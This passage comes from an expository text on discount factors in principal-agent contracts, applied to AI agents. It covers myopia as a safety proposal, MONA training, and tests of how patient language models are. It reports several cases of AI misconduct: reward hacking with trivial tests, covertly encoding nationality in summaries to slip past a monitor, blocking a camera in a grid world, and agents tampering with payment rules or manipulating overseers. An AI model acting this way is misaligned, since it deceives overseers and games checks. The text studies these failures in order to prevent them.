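A firm with high productivity always gets the efficient amount. The supplier undersupplies during a run of low reports to discourage a productive firm from starting such a run dishonestly. A high report ends the run, so the supplier no longer needs to undersupply and stops. The next low report starts a new run, and the firm is again 8% short. Krasikov and colleagues call this a restart contract. The shortfall is modest in this example, but it keeps recurring, and a more patient supplier would not eliminate it. The supplier's average profit approaches the whole surplus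 only if the firm's discount factor approaches 1 as well as the supplier's.

The formula assumes that low-productivity firms don't want to pose as high-productivity ones. This assumption can fail when productivity is very persistent, because a firm may then get much less capital after a low, a high and another low period than after three low periods. In such cases, the number of histories the best contract has to distinguish grows exponentially with time. In a numerical example, using the best restart contract instead cost the supplier at most 4% of its profit.

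Krasikov and colleagues also asked how patient a firm the supplier would prefer. If productivity is almost independent from one period to the next, rents are small and the supplier prefers a firm as patient as itself. If productivity rarely changes, it prefers a myopic firm, which demands less rent. In their numerical example, with γP = 0.8 and a 90% chance that productivity stays the same, the supplier did best with a firm at one of these extremes and worse with any firm in between. With hidden information, then, a principal may be better off with an agent far less patient than she is, whereas a matching discount factor was always best when the agent shared her goals and had an accurate model.

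### Contracts that swing back and forth

The cycles in the supplier's contract depend on the firm's luck. But Opp and Zhu (2015), in *Impatience versus Incentives*, found that self-enforcing contracts with an impatient agent typically cycle even when nothing is random. No court upholds these contracts, and they last only as long as both sides prefer to continue.

*Impatience vs. incentives* (Zhu and Opp, 2014), their earlier draft, describes two forces that shape the later years of such a contract. Differences in patience favour the more patient side, as in the prize example. Incentives favour the agent, because the prospect of good terms later gives it a reason to behave well now. If the agent is more patient, both forces favour it and the terms eventually settle. If the agent is less patient, the forces conflict, and when the conflict is strong the best contract alternates between favouring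 the principal and favouring the agent. The agent accepts a period of poor terms because good terms follow, and the principal, who cares more about the distant future, gains from all the later periods in which the agent's terms are poor.

Chou, Itoh and Chen (2018) show in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Hidden Action and Unequal Discounting* that when the principal can't observe the agent's effort, the best terms may change over time, even if the agent has no private information and the principal can fine it.

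### How long to wait before paying

Late payment also gives the principal time to find out what the agent did. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long she should wait. The agent runs a physical system with either a careful or a careless control rule, and the principal sees only noisy measurements. After T steps she uses a statistical test to compare how likely the measurements are under each rule, and pays a bonus if the result favors the careful rule strongly enough. The paper sets γA to 0.995 and γP to 0.998, on the grounds that a small business can earn more on its money than a large institution.

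If T is short, noise hides the difference between the rules, and the bonus has to be large to make up for the chance that a careful agent goes unrewarded. If T is long, the agent discounts the bonus heavily. So the principal's cost falls and then rises as T increases. In one example, about keeping a power grid's frequency stable, the best T was 18 steps, or 1.8 seconds, with a bonus of $31.65. In another, about an insurer that pays a customer to lose weight, it was 80 weeks, with a bonus of $217.02.

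The agent's utility in these examples is the square root of its pay, so each step of delay multiplies the principal's cost by γP/γA², or about 1.008. Over 80 weeks this raises the cost by 90%. Jeong and colleagues attribute the increase to the gap between the discount factors, but the cost would still rise by 17% if both factors were 0.998, because the agent bears the effort early and its utility grows more slowly than its pay.

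The same discount factor of 0.995 gives the dieter a horizon of nearly four years and the power company one of 20 seconds, because their time steps differ in length. No difference in investment returns could explain that gap. The 1.8 seconds therefore illustrates the method but is little help in deciding how to pay real power companies.

### When the agent is the patient side

If γA is above γP, (γP − γA)x changes sign and delay saves the principal money. Suppose her discount factor is 0.9, the agent's is 0.95, and she owes the agent something worth 100 to it today. She can offer to pay 167 ten steps from now instead, which the agent values equally and which costs her only 58 in today's terms.

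| Delay (steps) | Payment the agent values at 100 today | Cost to the principal today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 167 | 58 |
| 50 | 1,300 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 16,900 | 0.45 |

Waiting longer always costs her less, so she has no best contract, just as the patient fund manager with linear utility had no best date to start spending. Krasikov and colleagues note that the supplier in their model, facing a more patient firm, would try to borrow without limit in a kind of Ponzi scheme. If the contract caps the payments, a best contract exists again. The supplier then provides the same capital as it would if both parties were equally patient, and the difference in patience affects only the timing of payments.

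Diminishing returns to money also reduce what she gains by delaying pay. If the agent's utility is the square root of its pay, she has to offer 279 in ten steps to replace 100 today, which costs her 97 instead of 58. *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?* (Possamaï and Touzi, 2020) finds the general limit in a standard model of a worker whose effort the principal can't see. With square-root utility, the limit is a discount rate twice the agent's. If her rate is below that, the best contract looks much as it would if both were equally patient. If it is at or above that, no best contract exists, because she can come as close as she likes to getting maximum effort at no cost by making small payments along the way and promising an enormous one after an extremely long time. Discount factors of 0.9 for her and 0.95 for the agent give a ratio of 2.05, just past the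 limit.

Nobody signs such contracts, and one reason is that real ones end. Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang (2025), in *Contracting with discretionary bonuses*, gave the contract a fixed end date and allowed only a limited number of bonuses. They proved that even a principal who could dictate the agent's effort can't then get maximum effort for nothing. For the case where she can't see the effort, they simulated the best contract with a single bonus:

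- If the principal's discount rate is far above the agent's, she never offers a sign-on bonus.
- If it is only moderately above, she offers one to agents who have good alternatives elsewhere, and makes other agents wait.
- If the agent is the less patient side, she offers one to agents with poor alternatives, except those with the very poorest, who might take the money and leave.

As they allowed more bonuses, the later ones grew and the sign-on bonus gradually disappeared.

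An impatient principal can also delay information, not just payment. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021) describes the head of a laboratory who knows whether a project would help a junior researcher's career. She wants him to finish it either way, but he would rather drop it if it wouldn't help him. If time alone reveals nothing about the project's quality, she gains by releasing information over time only if she is less patient than he is. In that case, her best policy is to say nothing for as long as he will keep working without the information, and then tell him everything.

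Suppose the researcher's discount rate is 5% per step, the principal's is 10%, and projects finish at a rate of 10% per step. If she could speak only at the start, suppose she could persuade him to take on at most half of the bad projects, which would give her 50% of what she would get if he worked on all of them to the end. If she stays silent for 4.6 steps and then tells the truth, he is just willing to start every project, and she gets 60%. She gains because he works on the bad projects early and quits them only later. If her discount rate were 2%, she would get only 43% by waiting and should speak at the start. However, if slow progress is a sign of a bad project, later disclosure helps a patient principal too, because good news can stop the researcher from giving up.

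### Paying an artificial agent

Workers want wages because they can spend them, whereas a reward in machine learning is a number that the training process uses to adjust the agent's policy. A large reward costs the developer no more than a small one, so promising larger rewards later wastes nothing. A developer who knew both the principal's discount factor, γP, and the agent's, γA, could cancel the mismatch by multiplying the reward at step t by (γP/γA)^t. After the agent discounts at γA, the original reward would then have the weight γP^t, which is the weight the principal gives it. With γP = 0.995 and γA = 0.99, the reward would have to be multiplied by 1.65 at step 100 and by 154 at step 1,000. Rewards that grow this fast would probably bring back the instability that led the developer to lower γA.

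After training, a promise of reward matters only if the agent has learned to respond to such promises. The principal could instead offer something scarce, such as money or computing time, but she would then face the same costs as any employer, including the waste from paying an impatient agent late. A patient agent would mostly save the resources she gave it.

The power to make binding promises is also distributed differently. The supplier in the contract model can bind itself, while the firm can leave. Software usually can't leave. If the principal can count on this, she can pay an impatient agent at once and collect the work later, which is the trade that Lehrer and Pauzner found so hard to sustain. But the developer can retrain, replace or delete the agent before a payment falls due, and the agent has no court to appeal to. Suppose the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 believes that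 at each step there is a 6% chance that the promise will lapse. It then values the promise as if its factor were 0.893. To replace 100 today she has to offer 310 in ten steps, which costs her 108 if she keeps her word. The saving from the agent's patience has vanished. (A principal whose own preferences reverse over time would have even more trouble making such promises credible.)

An agent's beliefs about its future can thus matter as much as its discount factor. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026), written with delegation to AI systems in mind, studies contracts for an agent that has a wrong model of the world. In small random problems with five states and three steps, a principal who knew the true model promised more than she would have promised a correctly informed agent, but paid out less. The agent overestimated what it would receive,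 and the principal gained. Similarly, an agent that wrongly expected to run forever would overvalue late pay, and a principal could reward it with promises that seldom came due.

All these models assume that the payment rule stays as written and that the principal knows everything the agent could do. A capable agent might be able to change the rule, falsify the measurements or simply pay itself. Late payment makes this more tempting. The promise of 16,900 at step 100 is worth 100 to the agent when it signs, but about 16,000 one step before payment. An agent that would not have tampered with the contract for 100 might well do so for 16,000. By then, the principal also has an equally strong motive to break her promise.

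The principal can avoid the build-up at moderate cost by paying a steady wage of 5 per step forever, which is also worth 100 to this agent and costs her 50 in today's terms. The pay still to come is never worth more than 100 to the agent, so the temptation doesn't grow. But she must always owe the agent something, so that it has something to lose by cheating. In the ten-step job, the outstanding pay had to be worth at least 5 to the agent at every step. If the agent could seize that pay at a cost to itself of less than 5, no schedule of payments, early or late, would be sure to keep it honest.

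## Building short-sighted agents and measuring the patience of trained ones

Seizing control, hoarding money and hiding one's aims from an overseer usually mean giving up something now for a later benefit. An agent that gives later rewards no weight (γA = 0) would therefore have little reason to do any of them, and some researchers have proposed making agents myopic on purpose. Such an agent would give up nothing now to avoid being shut down later. It would never save money for future use, and it would not behave well in training just to get a chance to act differently once people rely on it.

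*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the proposal, gives the example of an agent that imitates a person. If the agent cared about later rewards, it might give her a very simple plan so that it could more easily imitate her carrying it out. A myopic agent wouldn't, because giving her such a plan would make its current imitation worse.

### A shorter horizon can be more dangerous

Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't always make it safer, even when it shares its principal's rewards. Suppose the agent looks after an orchard that earns 1 per step from fruit forever. It could instead sell the trees for timber, which earns nothing for three steps and then a single payment of 20. With a discount factor of γ, selling is worth 20γ³ and keeping the trees is worth 1/(1−γ).

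A principal with a discount factor of 0.99 values selling at 19.4 and keeping the trees at 100. An agent with a factor of 0.9 values selling at 14.6 and keeping the trees at 10, so it sells, and she loses four fifths of the orchard's value. An agent with a factor of 0.4 values selling at 1.3 and keeping the trees at 1.7, so it keeps picking fruit, as she wants. As the agent's horizon shortens, it first starts to use up her resources for a quick gain, and it becomes harmless again only when the horizon is very short.

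The horizon has to be shorter for a more capable agent, which would need fewer steps to sell the trees.

| Steps needed to sell the trees | Discount factors at which the agent sells |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.45 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 0 | everything below 0.95 |

If the agent can sell the trees at once, even γA = 0 doesn't protect them. A very capable system might do a lot of damage within hours or even seconds, so a horizon that made one system harmless could be the most dangerous choice for its successor. The developer also has to make sure the system is as short-sighted as intended, and find a way to get useful work out of it.

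### Why a myopic agent might still act for the future

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a button to test whether an agent is really myopic. Pressing it gives the agent +1 in the current episode (one run of a task from start to finish) and −10 in the next. A myopic agent that wants reward should always press it. An agent that leaves it alone gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive agent would. The essay describes several ways in which an agent with γ = 0 could still end up leaving the button alone:

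- It may reason about its own earlier decisions. The agent in the previous episode thought in the same way, so if this one presses the button, that one probably pressed it too. Pressing then goes with a total of −9 and refraining with 0.
- It may not know which step it is in. If pressing took 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent would refrain if it saw more than a 10% chance of being one of them.
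- It may have a different goal. An agent that only wants to leave the button alone is myopic too. Some myopic goal fits any sequence of actions, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe.

The essay also describes an agent that suspects its past self is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. Such an agent might give up reward to benefit that past self.

To prevent such reasoning, the essay suggests giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, so that they never cooperate with copies of themselves or doubt where they are. Developers may find it difficult to keep an agent naive about these subjects while it becomes more capable at everything else.

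Myopia also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its immediate reward, for example by manipulating the overseer who approves its actions. The developer could hide anything that might sway the overseer, but she would then know less about what she was approving. If an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI, the overseer can't judge how it will affect other readers without reading the propaganda, which may persuade her.

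### Cooperating with a future self

A learner can act for its future self without any such reasoning. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had simple learners play a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each learner's opponent was its own previous action. Cooperating lowered the learner's reward by 1/2 at the current step and raised it by 1 at the next, so it was worthwhile only if the discount factor γ was above 1/2. All the learners had γ = 0, so they should have defected every time.

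A basic learning method defected almost every time. But in three of five runs with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, the learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last action, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection usually followed defection, for a reward of −1/2. Its estimates for the two actions therefore stayed close, although defecting always gave a reward 1/2 higher at the current step.

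Population-based training also led to cooperation. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated with their future selves tended to score better, so the method copied them. It therefore favoured far-sighted behaviour even though each learner was short-sighted.

Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this by moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. But with only ten learners and very frequent copying, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where recommenders tried to predict which articles users would click. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate but also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. A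 recommender can predict better by learning about its users or by making them more predictable, and a developer who measures only accuracy can't tell which happened.

Setting the discount factor γ to zero inside the learner doesn't make the whole training process myopic. A company that tries several versions of a model and keeps the one that retains the most users after a month is selecting for long-term effects, whatever discount factor it used in training.

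### Letting the overseer look ahead

A myopic agent can do long-term work if someone else does the looking ahead. In Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the overseer judges how much each action improves the agent's later prospects, and the agent receives this judgement as part of its immediate reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent picks the action with the highest value of

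immediate reward + approval

Suppose the approval equals γP times the expected value of the next state under the principal's best policy. Her best policy then maximises the sum of reward and approval at each step, so an agent with γA = 0 acts as she would want. Farquhar and colleagues prove a result of this kind. They also prove that if the approval measures how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Imitation can't offer a better guarantee, since a perfect imitator does exactly as well as the expert.

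The agent's choices now depend on the overseer's discount factor. If the principal's factor is 0.995 but the overseer uses 0.99 to calculate her approval, the myopic agent will refuse the ten-step upgrade of the machine, just as an agent with a factor of 0.99 would.

The approval may also have to be very accurate. With a discount factor of 0.995, starting the upgrade now is worth 209.24 to the principal, and starting it one step later is worth 209.20. If the overseer overrates the old machine by 0.05, the agent will put off the upgrade. If the same error recurs at every step, the agent will never upgrade, and the principal will lose the full 9.2 that the upgrade was worth to her.

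A myopic agent given perfect approval behaves like a perfect far-sighted agent, so myopia makes it no safer. The safety benefit arises when the measured reward differs from what the principal wants. An agent can then engage in *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, with the agent preparing at one step and collecting the reward later. A myopic agent gets no reward for the preparation unless the overseer approves of it. This can prevent the hack even if she doesn't recognise the preparation as harmful, as long as she sees no benefit in it.

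### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises its total reward over an episode. Two of their tests used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. In these tests, both agents received the same rewards, but the MONA agent learned from each step's reward separately.

In the first test, the agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases even if they covered very little. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent kept writing the same trivial test case. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The myopic agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Overall, the myopic agent earned less measured reward than the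 ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of good test cases.

In the second test, the agent summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The myopic agent averaged about 0.4.

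The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to signal the applicant's nationality covertly through the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the myopic agent's hardly changed. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing.

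The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in for double the reward. The myopic agent's approval came from the values of a policy that does the task properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original experiment's published data.

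| Training method | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that already cheated every time, and it stopped cheating. MONA can therefore remove cheating as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent will earn less measured reward than an ordinary one "almost by definition". In these tests, the lost reward came from cheating or from using nationality. Elsewhere, it could come from good plans that no overseer understands in advance. Their example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For the systems of 2025, they recommended better monitoring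 instead of MONA, which they saw as a method for later systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming test, the agent could still write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test case. The developer therefore has to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which may be hard with a very capable agent, as it was with the orchard.

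Giving the agent a slightly longer horizon has mixed effects. In Camera Dropbox, agents that looked more steps ahead cheated more often, but when the approval was noisy, they needed a longer horizon to do the task well. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could have a longer horizon before they started cheating, but a developer would seldom know how many steps the simplest hack takes. A longer horizon can also reduce reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead ends at −91.

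The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the approval reflected how well that decision turned out. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, because doing so led to better results. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good, even though checking its results would seem more reliable.

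Human judgement is expensive, so developers would probably train a model to supply the approval. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox, using models that predicted whether an action was part of proper behaviour or of cheating. His best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have needed more training. Because the agent usually failed at the task, its result is weak evidence about whether a competent agent would cheat.

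### Where a trained agent's horizon comes from

In the Camera Dropbox experiments with neural networks, the discount factor γ was 1, but the MONA agent was still myopic because the code split each run into single-step episodes before the agent learned from them. Someone who checked only γ would have concluded that this agent was infinitely patient and that Krueger's cooperating learners were perfectly myopic.

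Episodes matter in the same way for language models. Developers often train them on problems with answers that a program can check, and give every token of an answer equal credit for the final score. This amounts to γ = 1 within the episode and no weight on anything after it. The models that Ayoub and colleagues trained with a discounted reward are an exception. If an episode is one answer, influencing the next conversation earns the model no reward. If it is a day-long project, the last hour counts as much as the first. A developer who moves from short questions to long projects lengthens the agent's horizon without changing γ.

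Cutting off an episode also differs from discounting because it removes all direct weight from later rewards, however large they are. A discounting agent still gives some weight to rewards beyond its effective horizon, so a large enough distant reward can outweigh all the nearer ones.

Even without cut-offs, an agent may not be maximising reward discounted by the factor set in its code. Many agents learn by an *actor-critic* method, in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. To maximise the discounted value from the start of an episode, the actor's update for step t should be weighted by γ^t. Common implementations use γ in the critic's estimates but omit this weight.

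Omitting the weight makes no difference to the best policy if the actor can choose separately in every state. Neural networks usually can't, because the same parameters affect their choices in many states. Suppose an actor has to take the same action at steps 0 and 200. One action gains 1 at step 0, and the other gains 2 at step 200. With γ = 0.99, the later gain is worth only 0.27 at the start, so the actor should choose the first action. Without the weight, the later gain counts as 2 in the update, so the agent learns to choose the second action, as it would with no discounting, even though its code sets γ to 0.99.

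A trained model may also look further ahead than its training rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs. Developers may therefore have to measure how patient a finished model is.

### What language models say about waiting

Psychologists often measure people's patience with a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The answers give an estimate of k, the parameter of hyperbolic discounting. A reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave this questionnaire to several language models and compared the results with earlier results from people.

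| Who answered | k per day | Delay that halves a reward's value | Value today of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 days | $10 |
| Other people | 0.013 | 77 days | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days | $52 |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days | $63 |

By this measure, the models are much more patient than people. If they chose for a typical person the way they answered here, they would make her wait for money she would rather have now.

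But Rios-Sialer and colleagues got the opposite result with a second method. For each question, they raised or lowered the later sum until the model changed its answer. On this test, Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, which makes it less patient than people.

The same model favored immediate money even more strongly when it reasoned before answering. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When the later sum was only $85, it cited liquidity and possible inflation as reasons for refusing. In one case, while playing a heroin patient, it argued for taking the money today and then answered "later". In the same role, the larger Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had immediately, and described this as practice in controlling impulses.

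A single value of k can also hide the fact that a model's answers don't follow any discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and let the models reason before choosing. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for a longer delay than for a shorter one, which no positive discount rate can explain. Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, though it discounted only weakly over short ones.

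### Instructions and the order of the options

The wording of a prompt can change how patient a model appears. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told twelve models to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another, then offered them choices between sums of about 20 cents. The answers could imply a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so a model that fully followed both instructions would show a gap of 0.33 between the two conditions.

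Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that gap. Both also chose more patiently in the role of a finance minister and less patiently in a disaster scenario. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to think about it. Some of the other models gave the same answer to every prompt, and others seemed to answer almost at random. None of the models changed its answers based on the user's country. An assistant that can adopt its user's patience would be useful to a principal, but Mazyaki and colleagues tested only general instructions and roles, with very small sums.

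The order of the options can also affect which one a model chooses. In another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt gave no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum almost every time if it was listed second, but only about 20% of the time if it was listed first. Averaging the two results would make these models look moderately patient, when they were mostly picking the second option. Claude Opus 4.7 and the small Qwen models were much less sensitive to the order.

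Some prompts also set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month payment could meet. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose that payment. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment about half the time, usually because it came first in the list. Stronger models give much more sensible answers about time, but this test measures whether they understand a deadline, not how much they discount.

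### Do the answers predict what a model will do?

People's answers to such questions are related to their behaviour. People dependent on heroin gave less patient answers than others, and in Epper and colleagues' study of middle-aged Danes, those who made more patient choices tended to be richer. But the Danes were choosing between real payments. A language model that picks $20 today doesn't receive $20, and it may just be writing what a sensible person or a helpful assistant would say.

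There is some evidence that a model's choices and its other writing have a common cause. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B that was linked to its preference between short-term and long-term options. When they strengthened this pattern, the odds that the model preferred a long-term answer rose by a factor of about 3.4, and its open-ended advice shifted from dealing with immediate problems towards long-term strategy. Advice is only text, though, and they leave tests of models that act over many steps to future work.

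A low k may also be weak evidence of how an agent behaves within a task. At 0.0016 per day, a reward loses less than 0.2% of its value over a day, so the questionnaire result implies almost no discounting during a day's work. A model could give these answers and still cut corners to finish sooner if its training had rewarded short solutions. It could also give impatient answers about money but work steadily towards a goal hours away if its training had weighted rewards equally at every step of an episode.

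A developer could measure an agent's conduct more directly by giving it tasks with known switch points. Suppose the agent runs the machine from the earlier chapters and can make upgrades of different lengths, each raising earnings by 10%. If it makes the five-step upgrade but refuses the ten-step one, its discount factor is between about 0.981 and 0.9905, and its horizon is between 53 and 105 steps. Upgrades of six to nine steps would narrow the range further. The result holds only if the agent is maximising the machine's earnings and expects to run it long enough to benefit. An agent that expects the test to end after twelve steps would refuse the ten-step upgrade however patient it was.
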